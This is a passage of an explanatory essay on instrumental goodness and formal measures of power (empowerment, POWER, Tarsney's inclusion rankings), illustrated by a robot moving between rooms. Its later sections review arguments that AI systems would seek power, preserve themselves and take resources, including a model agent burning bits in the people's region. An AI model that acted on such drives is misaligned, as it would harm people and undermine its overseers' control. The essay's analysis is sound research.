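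The subtraction matters most when a state has a reward of its own and also leads to further reward. Suppose the robot has two ends, reaching B and visiting the workshop, and the workshop visit has a reward of 0.3. The value of the workshop is then 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, but it is still a good only to the extent of 0.9. Similarly, the ride to work is worth something to someone who enjoys cycling, even on a day when the office turns out to be shut.

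The size of these numbers depends on the reward the observer chose. If the reward for reaching B were 10 instead of 1, every figure for B would be ten times as large, but the robot would be no better placed. So we can compare the hall with the workshop for one end, but comparing goods across different ends or minds requires a common scale, which this calculation doesn't provide.

To tell whether a change has helped or harmed, the observer also has to compare the figures for two states. Moving from the hall to room A lowers the robot's figure for end B from 0.81 to 0, so the move is harmful. Painting the workshop green leaves its figure at 0.9, so it is neither useful nor harmful. In *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, another chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, von Wright adds that a thing can favour an end either by bringing us nearer to it or by stopping something from taking us further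 away. Suppose there is an even chance that a caretaker will lock the door to B before the robot gets through. The workshop's figure is then 0.45. Wedging the door open restores it to 0.9 without moving the robot closer to B.

### Taking away the gripper

Suppose the machine in the workshop has broken, so the robot arrives with only its wheels and can't open either door. The workshop is now worth 0 for end B, and so is the hall, since the only way to B was through the workshop. The robot's end and the doors are the same as before, but the workshop is no longer a good because the robot's means have changed.

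The same method can measure the value of a thing, such as the gripper, by comparing a state that includes it with one that doesn't. In the workshop, having the gripper is worth 0.9 for end B, because the value is 0.9 with it and 0 without it. In the hall, a gripper adds nothing if the machine works, because a robot without one would get one in the workshop anyway, so the value is 0.81 either way. If the machine is broken, having the gripper in the hall is worth 0.81. So an observer can't tell how much the gripper is worth without knowing what else the robot has or can get.

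Carl Menger's *Principles of Economics* (1871), the founding work of the school Mises later joined, sorts goods by how far they are from satisfying a need. Bread is a good of the first order, flour of the second, grain and the mill of the third, and the field of the fourth. Menger warns that a good's order isn't a property of the thing itself. Likewise, the hall is one move from success if the robot's end is A, and two if it is B.

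In a later section of the book, which Anthony Comegna has republished, Menger describes someone who has flour, salt, yeast, tools and labour but no water or fuel. These things are no longer goods for making bread, though they may still be goods for something else. His historical example is the American Civil War, which cut off Europe's main source of cotton in 1862. The mill workers kept their skills, but much of their labour stopped being a good until cotton arrived from elsewhere.

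Menger also argues that if people lost all taste for tobacco, pipes, humidors and the expertise of the tobacco graders in Havana would stop being goods. The land and many of the farm tools would remain goods, because people could use them to grow something else. This is like changing the robot's end from B to A, except that land serves many ends and the workshop serves only two. A measure of power has to average over these different ends.

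The goods here are states, which are in one respect easier to work with than Menger's goods, which are things and useful actions. When one of two doctors in a small town stops practising, the other gains a monopoly, and Menger has to count the first doctor's inaction as a good for the second. If goods are states, the calculation only has to compare the town with two doctors to the town with one.

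### Hands, lungs and hammers

Two people with the same end can need different things. Von Wright imagines a man who wants to become a good runner and wonders whether to give up smoking. Smoking may hold him back but not another man with the same ambition and a different constitution. In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, he makes the same point about a knife with a small handle, which is better for a man with small hands than for a man with big ones. He insists that these judgments are still true or false, since the size of a man's hands is a fact about him.

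A hammer has to be heavy enough to drive a nail and light enough for someone to swing accurately. Christine Korsgaard (2025) argues in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* that both requirements are about the user, even though the first seems to be about the nail, because a heavy, flat head is useful only to a creature with arms and hands. The hammer doesn't work at all for a fish. In the terms used here, a hammer within reach can raise the value of a carpenter's state, but it doesn't change the value of a fish's state, even if the fish somehow had a driven nail as its end.

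That is also why calling something a good hammer is different from calling it a good in the present sense. Von Wright uses "instrumental goodness" for how well a thing serves the purpose that belongs to its kind. A good carving knife carves well, even if nobody uses it. Something is useful, or has what he calls "utilitarian goodness", if it favours an end that someone is actually pursuing. A blunt knife is a poor knife, but it may be the most useful thing in the room to a man tied up with rope. Even an excellent gripper is worth nothing to the robot if the robot's end is A. The calculation measures usefulness, so instrumental goodness affects it only where a better tool makes success more likely or quicker.

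### Goods that the mind doesn't know about

Menger gives four conditions for a thing to be a good, all of which must hold at once. There must be a human need, the thing must have properties that let it help satisfy that need, people must know that it can do so, and they must have enough command of the thing to direct it to the need. The need corresponds to the end, the properties to how the world responds to actions, and command to what the mind's effectors and tools allow it to do.

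The formula leaves out Menger's condition about knowledge. V(s) is the value under the best policy available, whether or not the mind would find that policy. For example, a sick man's cupboard might contain an unlabelled bottle of medicine that would cure him. He can take it, so the formula counts having the bottle as a good. For Menger, the medicine is a useful thing but not a good, because the man doesn't know what it does.

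An observer can include this condition by replacing the best policy with the one the mind will in fact follow. If the robot doesn't know which workshop door leads to B and picks one at random, the workshop is worth half of 0.9, or 0.45. The 0.9 figure is right for measuring what the robot could achieve from the workshop, for example with a better map, while 0.45 is better for predicting how often it will succeed today. Both are valid, but an observer who switches between them without noticing will see states become goods or stop being goods when only the measure has changed.

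The opposite mistake is to treat something as a good when it isn't one. Menger calls such things "imaginary goods", and his examples include charms, love potions and divining rods. Von Wright separates the real good from the apparent one. A man may choose one knife over another because he thinks it will serve him better, and be wrong. If the machine in the workshop has broken and nobody has told the robot, it will still roll to the workshop on its way to B. The workshop is then only an apparent good. An observer should run the calculation with the robot's beliefs about the building to predict where it will go, and with the facts to predict whether it will get to B.

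Menger's list also includes things that serve needs he thinks people only imagine they have, such as medicines for non-existent diseases, idols and instruments of torture. The medicines are worth 0 on the present definition too, since they can't make anyone healthier. But instruments of torture are goods for a torturer's end of causing pain, because he really has that end and they help him achieve it. The calculation takes a mind's ends as given, so an observer can't use it to rule out an end for being foolish or cruel.

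### Whether the end itself is good

On this view, an unlocked window is a good for a burglar. Many people will think that this leaves out the most important question, and it seems perverse to call the window a good at all. Von Wright accepts this consequence in *Good and Action*, where he says that the usefulness of an act depends only on what it causes, so there can be good means to bad ends. Korsgaard similarly accepts that a steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who hopes to work as an assassin, but she says that is no reason to help him develop them. She reserves "just-plain-good" for ends that we judge, on reflection, to be worth bringing about.

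G. E. Moore uses the word more strictly. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he distinguishes "good as means" from "good as end". A thing is good as a means if it will have good effects, and good as an end if it itself has the property of goodness. The burglar's window would be good as a means only if the results of the burglary were good.

The arithmetic is much the same in both cases. For Moore, the best action is the one that, together with its consequences, contains the greatest sum of intrinsic value. V(s) also adds what a state is worth in itself to the worth of what follows from it. But the robot's rewards record what the robot is trying to bring about. If they instead recorded what is really good in itself, subtracting a state's own reward from V(s) would leave roughly what Moore means by good as a means. Anyone who wants to use the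 calculation in ethics therefore has to supply rewards that record what is good in itself.

Moore thought that deciding what to do always requires two judgments, one about what has intrinsic value and one about what causes what. He complained that philosophers had confused these judgments, some assuming that nothing impossible could have intrinsic value and others that whatever is necessary must have it. Subtracting a state's own reward guards against the second error. The workshop, for example, is necessary for reaching B but gives no reward itself.

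Philosophers still disagree about what makes a final end good. Aaron Abma's survey *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* describes the choice as between goodness for someone and goodness without reference to anyone, and some philosophers accept both. Korsgaard holds that everything good is good for someone. In *On Having a Good* (2014), she acknowledges an apparent problem with this view. A world of happy people seems better than a world of miserable ones, even if the two worlds contain different people, so that the happy world is better for nobody. The calculation can't settle the disagreement, because it always starts from one mind and one set of ends.

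The subtraction also doesn't show where an end gets its worth. Korsgaard argues in an earlier paper, *Two distinctions in goodness*, that philosophers often confuse the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. A runner might treasure a medal for its own sake, although it would be worth little to her if she hadn't won the race. Keeping the medal is then a final end, and its reward goes into r(s), even though its worth depends on something outside it.

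### When success is bad for the mind

A state can advance a person's ends and still leave the person worse off. Von Wright observes that people sometimes say it was good for a man that his plan failed, though whatever ruined the plan was harmful to it. He calls something beneficial when it promotes the good of a being, meaning its welfare. Usefulness is a purely causal matter, but to call something beneficial we must also judge whether its effects are part of that being's good.

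The calculation covers only the causal question. If a man wants both a promotion and his health, an observer can do the calculation once for each, and may find that a job with night shifts is good for the first and bad for the second. This handles many ordinary cases, but not a man who doesn't care about his health. Von Wright discusses someone with a painless organ defect who doesn't want to do any of the things it prevents. Von Wright would still call the organ bad, because people normally want to do those things. But the defect makes no difference to how good the man's state is for his own ends.

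So it is safer to say that the workshop is good for reaching B than that it is good for the robot. Von Wright thinks that only beings with a life have a good of their own. On his view, oil is good for a car only because it keeps the car fit for its owner's purposes, and talk of the car's own welfare is metaphorical. Korsgaard likewise holds that the good began with life. Both could agree that the workshop is worth 0.9 for end B without thinking that the robot is happier there.

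### Limits on intermediate goals

A good is valuable for what it leads to, so a mind has a reason not to ruin what comes next. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell emphasized this in January 2025, arguing that intermediate goals come with limits that final goals lack.

In their example, someone wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. There is no cocoa in the house, so getting some becomes an intermediate goal. If the oven melts once the cake is finished, the baker has lost nothing that matters to them. But if the oven melts just after they get the cocoa, or if they smash the eggs and spill the milk in their rush to the shop, the cake becomes much harder to bake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits, because the baker must not ruin anything else the cake needs.

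These limits follow from the calculation. Suppose baking takes one turn and replacing an oven takes five. Having cocoa and a working oven is worth 0.9 to the baker. Having cocoa and a molten oven is worth 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 0.53. If no new oven is available, that state is worth 0, and the cocoa is like Menger's flour without water. Once the cake is finished, nothing that happens to the oven can change the baker's total. Similarly, a robot that enters the workshop on its way to B should avoid breaking its gripper, but a robot whose only end is to enter the workshop has no reason to be careful.

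Wentworth and Lorell compare the limits to corrigibility, roughly an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. A system that treated its tasks as intermediate goals might avoid damage that a system with the same tasks as final goals would ignore. One reader replied that corrigibility seemed to be a property of agents, and that it was unclear what a corrigible goal would be. Another worry was that such a system might convert everything it could into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost any purpose, and that it would have no reason to respect agents with other final goals.

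The response was that the limits should protect intermediate goals that serve a wide variety of final goals. A system might still build robots and batteries on a large scale, but only if it kept them available for other plans and didn't get in the way of those plans. The cake example doesn't justify limits this broad. The baker protects the oven because baking the cake requires it, but has no reason to leave cocoa in the shop for the next customer. A system would protect other people's plans only if it was serving many possible ends or didn't know which one it would have to serve, and its designers would have to arrange that.

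Another example is an agent that builds factories to make paperclips. It should check in advance that each step won't damage its ability to make paperclips later. The limits on its building come from its final goal and some foresight, so they last only as long as the agent keeps that goal in mind. If it came to want factories for their own sake, it might keep building them even after they had used up all the wire for paperclips.

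The example also makes the contrast with final goals sharper than it usually is in life, because the baker wants one cake and nothing else. If they also wanted toast the next morning, they would have a reason to look after the kitchen even after the cake was baked. So a final goal can come with limits too, when the mind has other final goals that depend on the same things.

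## How to measure a mind's power

The workshop is worth 0.9 to the robot if its end is room B and nothing if its end is room A. To measure how much power the workshop gives the robot, an observer needs a figure that covers both cases. One approach ignores ends and measures how much the robot can change with its effectors. Another averages the workshop's value over many different ends. The results often agree, but each approach leaves something out, and both depend on which outcomes the observer counts as different.

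### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for something useful to an organism of any species. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher rank, and a person with more money. They argued that the benefit in each case is having more options. But counting the actions an organism can take isn't enough to measure its options, because two actions may have the same result, and the same action may have different results on different occasions.

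Their solution is to treat the world as a communication channel from an agent's effectors to its own later sensors. The actions are the message sent, and the later sensor reading is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information that the reading could carry about the actions:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions, of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S)

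Here A₁ to Aₙ are n consecutive actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, and I is mutual information, in bits. The formula has no term for ends, so an observer can calculate an unfamiliar creature's empowerment by studying its limbs, senses and surroundings, without knowing what it wants.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose the robot's sensors detect its location, and it stays put once it reaches room A, B or C. In two moves from the hall it can end up in any of the three rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. From the workshop it can reach two rooms, which gives 1 bit, and in room A it has 0 bits. But over a single move the hall also gives 1 bit, because the robot can reach only room A or the workshop. The observer has to choose how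 far ahead to look, and that choice affects whether the hall gives higher empowerment than the workshop.

Chance lowers empowerment. The mouse on the ice can end up in either of two squares, but it goes the way it chose three times out of four. Its empowerment over one move is only about 0.19 bits, because where it ends up is a poor guide to what it chose.

Klyubin and colleagues also tested how empowerment depends on effectors. They simulated an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. The agent's 16-state sensor gave a rough direction to the source and capped its empowerment at 4 bits. A program searched for the set of moves that gave the most empowerment over four turns, with no move longer than four squares in any direction along the grid. The best sets reached 4 bits near the source but only 2.81 bits twenty squares away, where the agent couldn't travel far enough to change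 its direction from the source very much. When they allowed longer jumps, the agent could get 4 bits in every place they tried.

The sensors matter as much as the effectors, because they determine which results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if the reader's sensors register only the new page, but not if the reader can also feel which hand moved. An agent in a dark cave gains empowerment from being able to make a flash it can see, whether or not the flash is any use. A smoke alarm's siren may wake everyone in the building, but the alarm can't hear it, so the siren adds nothing to the alarm's empowerment over the next few seconds.

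### Influence that serves no end

Since empowerment doesn't depend on ends, it can be high when an agent can't achieve anything it is likely to want. In an example from *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), a machine assistant decides which of two sets of controls will work for a person with four possible goals. One set is seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. On each of three turns the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set lets the person achieve one of the goals on any one of the three turns, or none at all, so there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant trying to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the switches.

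Empowerment is a defensible measure when an observer, such as the assistant, has no idea what a person's ends are, because the person might want the switches in a particular pattern. But people care more about some differences than others, and an observer who knows this has a reason to use that knowledge.

An agent's actions can also carry full information about its goal without achieving it. Suppose someone swaps the doors in the workshop without telling the robot, so that it enters C whenever it is trying to reach B, and B whenever it is trying to reach C. You can still tell exactly which room it wanted from the room it enters, and it still has 1 bit of empowerment, but it always fails. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure that stays the same when goals are swapped like this can guarantee any level of success.

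Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power in bits but build it from goals:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the discounted probability that a person would achieve goal g if they pursued it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts as more power than a choice between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. If the goals are the three rooms and delay doesn't matter, the robot again has 1.58 bits in the hall, 1 in the workshop and 0 in room A. But if someone secretly swaps the workshop doors, C(g) falls to 0 for rooms B and C, and the workshop no longer gives the robot any power. This is because C(g) is calculated from a model of how the person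 will actually behave, including their mistakes.

The two measures also disagree in ordinary cases, which matters to an observer choosing between them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random 50-state environments and ranked the states in each by empowerment and by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These environments had no useless switches or swapped doors, so the disagreement came only from ordinary randomness in the outcomes of actions.

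### Plasticity

A mind that can affect its world can usually also be affected by it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its later actions. Mathematically, an agent and its environment are alike, since each receives signals and sends signals back, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment and vice versa. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing poker, and each is the other's environment. A larger pile of chips gives Alice more possible bets, which raises both her empowerment and how much Bob's play can depend on hers.

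Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize both how much it learns from its surroundings and how much it controls them over the same stretch of time. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At the left end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. At the right end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from it. In the rooms between, the mouse can do some of each.

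This limit applies to the influence an agent actually has, whereas Klyubin and colleagues measure the most it could have. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures actual influence, averaged over the states an agent encounters under its own policy. Potential influence is usually the better measure of power, because a rich person who spends nothing still has the power to spend.

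The robot has no plasticity in its usual building, because the result of every action is certain and the robot learns nothing new from its observations. Abel and colleagues tentatively suggest that a system is an agent only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. On that view, the robot that plans from a map wouldn't be an agent in this building. But if a coin toss decided each morning which workshop door led to B, and the robot checked before choosing, it would have 1 bit of plasticity. This resembles the earlier test of whether a system acts differently when its actions have different effects.

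### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they call POWER, takes the formula for how far a state is a good, V(s) − r(s), and averages it over many ends:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible ends, of (V(s) − r(s))

Each possible end is an assignment of rewards to states, and the observer decides how likely each assignment is. V(s) is the state's value for that end, and the formula subtracts the state's own reward, r(s), because the agent has no control over already being in that state. The fraction at the front, (1 − γ)/γ, stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If an agent receives a reward of 1 every turn, starting next turn, its total is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the fraction gives 1, so POWER is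 a weighted average of the reward the agent can get per turn.

For this to work, the robot's run must continue after it enters a room. Suppose it stays there forever and receives the room's reward every turn. A room that is the robot's end now also counts as a good, because being there leads to more turns there. Suppose too that each room's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and that the hall and workshop give no reward.

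In room A, the robot can only collect A's reward, which averages 1/2. From the workshop, it can go to whichever of B and C has the larger reward, which averages 2/3. From the hall, reaching B or C takes an extra turn, but this hardly matters if γ is close to 1, so the robot can choose the best of all three rooms, whose reward averages 3/4. In general, the best reward among n rooms averages n/(n + 1).

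Comparing goods across different ends requires a common scale, and this calculation provides one by drawing every reward from the same range. The observer chooses this scale, so it isn't a fact about the robot. With this range, POWER isn't 0 even where the agent has no choices. Room A scores 1/2 because a random room is worth that much on average, whether or not the robot can do anything. Only the amount above 1/2 comes from having options, so it would be wrong to say that the hall gives the robot one and a half times as much power as room A.

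Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on how patient the agent is. With γ at 0.9, the hall scores about 0.70. When γ is below about 0.82, the hall scores less than the workshop, and at 0.5 it scores only 0.56, because an impatient robot gives little weight to distant rooms and the hall has only one room next door. POWER also depends on whether an agent can stay in a place it reaches. Turner and colleagues compare an agent that can step next door but must come straight back with one that can stay there. Both have 1 bit of empowerment however far ahead one looks. But with γ close to 1, the first agent's POWER is 7/12 and the second's is 2/3, because the first can enjoy a better room next door only every other turn.

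POWER assumes that the agent will find the best policy for whatever end it has. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy on which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but this doesn't give you the power to win the lottery. They offer a second version, which uses the policy the agent would actually choose for each end. In one example, an agent can reach five final states, but two of them require particular actions among an enormous number of possible ones. With the same evenly spread rewards as before, an agent that knows nothing about its environment and acts at random scores 1/2. One that has found the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows about all five scores 5/6. This version takes account of what Hobbes called prudence, since an agent can gain power by learning while its effectors and surroundings stay the same.

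### Three shelves in room A

Suppose room A has always contained three shelves, and the robot can go to any of them and stay there. An observer who decides to count the shelves as separate outcomes, each with an independent reward, will now score room A at 3/4, because the robot can choose the best of three. The workshop still scores 2/3, so room A now ranks above it even though nothing in the building has changed.

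| State | Empowerment over one move | Empowerment over two moves | POWER with γ near 1 | POWER with γ near 1, counting shelves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| Workshop | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Room A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the robot's sensors can tell the shelves apart, empowerment changes in the same way, rising to 1.58 bits in room A. Whether they can is a fact about the robot, so empowerment leaves the observer less freedom here. But that fact may have little to do with power. A robot with precise enough sensors could distinguish a thousand positions along a single shelf, and being able to choose among them would hardly make up for being unable to leave the room.

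*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) rejects treating single states as goals, partly because the resulting set of goals behaves badly when someone makes the model of the world more detailed. With POWER, the observer can also adjust the rewards. If the choice of shelf doesn't matter for any likely end, all three shelves should always have the same reward, and room A goes back to 1/2. If the robot's job is to fetch things from particular shelves, separate rewards make sense, and room A really does offer more than the workshop.

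So an observer has to decide which ends are likely. If the observer is certain that the robot's end is room A, the robot has a POWER of 1 in room A and 0 in the workshop. Turner and colleagues accept that the measure depends on the chosen distribution of ends, and that under some distributions even a state in which the agent is permanently shut down has the highest POWER.

### Comparisons that hold for any likely ends

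Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids choosing a detailed distribution by comparing what an agent can bring about. He treats each option as a lottery, which assigns a probability to every final outcome. The robot in the hall can obtain any lottery over the three rooms, since it can also choose at random. In the workshop, it can obtain any lottery over B and C, and in room A only the certainty of A. The lotteries over the three rooms can be drawn as the points of a triangle with a room at each corner. The robot can reach the whole triangle from the hall, one edge from the workshop, and one corner from room A.

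Tarsney defines four ways for one position to give more power than another:

- **Inclusion:** it offers every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more.
- **Interiority:** all the other position's lotteries lie strictly inside its own set, away from the boundary.
- **Permuted inclusion:** it meets the condition for inclusion after the observer swaps some of the outcomes in the other position's lotteries.
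- **Permuted interiority:** it meets the condition for interiority after such a swap.

Inclusion ranks the hall as giving more power than the workshop or room A, but it doesn't rank those two against each other, because each offers something the other doesn't. Permuted inclusion also ranks the workshop above room A, because swapping A with B turns room A's only lottery into one that the workshop offers. Neither kind of interiority ranks any of the three places above another, because the workshop is an edge of the triangle and room A is a corner, so both lie on its boundary.

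Another comparison shows why interiority is worth having. Suppose a chute drops the robot into one of the three rooms with equal probability. This lottery is in the middle of the triangle, so the hall beats the chute on all four definitions. Any robot that prefers some rooms to others would do better in the hall than in the chute. But a robot that wants only B is no better off in the hall than in the workshop. Tarsney's comparisons also ignore delay, so the hall can beat the workshop by inclusion even when an impatient robot would have less POWER in the hall.

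Counting shelves reverses the ranking that permuted inclusion gives, because room A now offers lotteries over three outcomes and the workshop over only two. Plain inclusion still ranks the hall above both and leaves room A and the workshop unranked against each other. Plain inclusion is therefore safer for an observer who isn't sure how finely to divide the outcomes, though it leaves more pairs unranked.

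Inclusion can rank few real-life choices, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict which one an agent is more likely to choose if the observer knows almost nothing about its ends. His proof needs only three rooms and two control panels. The first panel lets the robot rule out a room, and chance then picks evenly between the other two. The second lets it name a favourite, which is picked with probability 3/5, while the others have probability 1/5 each. A robot that hates one room and likes the other two equally is sure to get a room it likes with the first panel, but has only a 4/5 chance with the second. A robot that likes only one room has a 1/2 chance of getting it with the first panel and a 3/5 chance with the second.

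So which panel gives more power depends on how easy the robot is to please. POWER can rank the panels only because the observer has already specified this. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ruling out a room scores 0.625 and naming a favourite scores 0.6, but the order would reverse if most rooms were nearly worthless and a few were excellent.

### Robustness and resources

Everyday claims about power often concern a single end. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) describes two people going to the airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That person has more power to reach the airport, even if neither will ever want anything else. Levinstein and Rushing call this "goal robust" power, which means being well placed to achieve an end however events turn out. It depends on the person's abilities as well as the end. For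 example, a car is a reliable way to get to work only for someone who can drive.

"Goal agnostic" power is being well placed to achieve many different ends, and POWER is designed to measure it. It depends partly on the observer, because it reflects how likely the observer thinks each end is. Robustness instead keeps the end fixed and varies what happens in the world.

Suppose builders add a second door from the workshop to room B. If doors always work, the workshop still scores 2/3 for POWER and 1 bit for empowerment, because the robot can reach the same rooms as before. But if each door has a one-in-ten chance of being jammed, and the robot has time to try both, its chance of reaching B rises from 0.9 to 0.99. POWER and the ordinary value of a state both include this gain if the observer's model includes jammed doors. The model will still leave out surprises that nobody thought of. A spare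 door or some cash may help with many of these, so an observer who leaves all mishaps out of the model will underestimate what the door and the cash are worth.

Levinstein and Rushing also describe "resource control" power, which is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. The president of the United States has an enormous amount of this power, but the office is useful for some ends and bad for others, such as playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. Many people would avoid becoming president, though most would happily accept an easy ten million dollars. So an observer who counts only money, staff and territory may be measuring something quite different from how well someone can achieve whatever they happen to want.

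### Power over others

None of these measures is directly about power over another mind. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if anyone suggested different toppings, the others would agree. Each friend has absolute power over the order, meaning that they could bring about any outcome with certainty, yet nobody dominates anyone. If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power to get mushrooms would limit another's power to avoid them.

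Power over others is better measured by how much one agent can raise or lower another's power than by plasticity, which is how much one party's behaviour depends on the other's signals. Someone who gives a stranger good directions influences where the stranger walks, but also makes them better able to get there. The robot in the hall has a POWER of 3/4 if a caretaker leaves the doors alone, but only 1/2 if the caretaker locks the door to the workshop, because only room A is left. The caretaker has this power over the robot even if they never use it and don't want to enter any of the rooms.

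One agent can also lose power without another gaining any. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that AI systems could make people lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, by disrupting those things without taking control themselves. In the robot's building, a fire that destroyed the workshop would lower the robot's score as much as a locked door would, but it wouldn't give anyone power over the robot.

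Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Empowerment and POWER leave out the ability to set goals. If someone manipulates a person into wanting only room A, every door in the hall stays open and the person's scores stay the same, though most people would say the manipulator had gained power over them. To detect this, an observer has to look at how the person came to have their ends, as well as their ability to achieve them.

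## How to predict whether a mind will seek power

The robot has more power in the hall than in room A, but an observer can't predict from that alone which way it will go. If its end is A, it will roll into A and permanently give up its other options. To predict whether a mind will seek power, an observer needs to know something about its ends, what it would have to give up for power, and how it makes decisions.

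In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of Power after power". He thinks greed is only part of the cause. Even a man who would be content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping what he needs to live well unless he acquires more. Kings, who have the most power, still go on to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. This reason for seeking power depends on other people. A farmer with enough land needs more only if somebody might take what he has, and a robot alone in a building would not have this reason to seek power.

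In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would, by default, try to preserve themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources, even without rivals. For example, a system that wants paperclips would expect fewer of them to exist if someone destroyed it. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate ends because those ends would serve a wide range of final ends. He added better technology and greater intelligence to the list of such intermediate ends. If he is right, we may be able to guess some of a mind's intermediate ends even when we can't guess its final ones.

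To get from there to a prediction about one agent takes several steps:

1. Some states are goods for most ends.
2. This agent has one of the ends that those states serve.
3. Reaching such a state is worth the cost and risk to this agent, compared with everything else it could do.
4. The agent will work this out, or behave as if it had.
5. Therefore, the agent will seek such a state.

The theorems below mainly support the first premise. Most objections are about whether the agent's end is typical and whether the power is worth what the agent gives up to get it.

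### Resources that make actions possible

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At every turn the agent acts in each region, and the resources it has assigned to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The robot's gripper would be a resource. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows a strategy that makes the total as high as possible.

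A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region that offers a cheap lunch. They prove that if the lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy takes resources from that region. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy takes some. This is also true of an agent that does care about the region, if it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

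The exceptions follow from these conditions. The agent has no reason to take resources if doing so would use up more than it gains, if they wouldn't help with its end, or if it could get them only by damaging something it values more.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. In a small version, two regions have four bits each. The agent can burn any bit, which ruins it forever and gives one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. People live in the first region, where every bit is 1. The second region has four 0s, and the agent wants as many 1s there as possible. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn two bits in the second region to flip the other two, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it gets four. An agent that also valued the people's 1s would still burn them all if it valued each less than half as much as a 1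 in the second region.

An agent that valued 1s more highly would leave the people's bits alone, but only because they are already 1s. If the people wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, the agent would flip or burn almost all the 0s. Critics of Omohundro had argued that powerful systems would trade with people, or ignore them because resources are plentiful elsewhere. In this model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking would. Having plentiful resources elsewhere doesn't stop it from taking the people's, because it can take both.

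The model assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy. The agent is also outside every region, so nothing can destroy it unless someone adds a special rule. The model therefore supports Omohundro's claim about resources better than his claim about self-preservation.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results unsurprising. He argues that an agent that cares nothing for a region will strip it, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. He adds that designers could make the agent value the people's region highly, since they choose how much it values each region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree. They recommend not building powerful maximisers, but also choosing goals that give the agent the right incentives. The theorems don't settle how hard it is to specify everything people want, which remains in dispute.

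### Counting ends in the robot's building

Turner and colleagues argue from symmetry. Suppose rooms A, B and C are equally likely to be the robot's end. The robot goes from the hall to the workshop if its end is B or C, which is two cases out of three. The proportion is the same if the robot likes the rooms to different degrees. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to the rooms. Room A gets the highest reward in two of them, and B or C gets it in the other four, so a patient robot goes to the workshop in four of the six.

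To see why, suppose we take any assignment in which A is best and swap A's reward with B's. The robot now prefers the workshop. Every assignment that favours A therefore has a partner that favours the workshop, and the assignments in which C is best favour the workshop too. This works for any three different numbers, so the observer doesn't have to decide how large the rewards are likely to be. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements in this way when they say that "most" reward functions favour an option. The argument requires one side of the choice to contain a copy of the other, as B and C together contain a copy of A.

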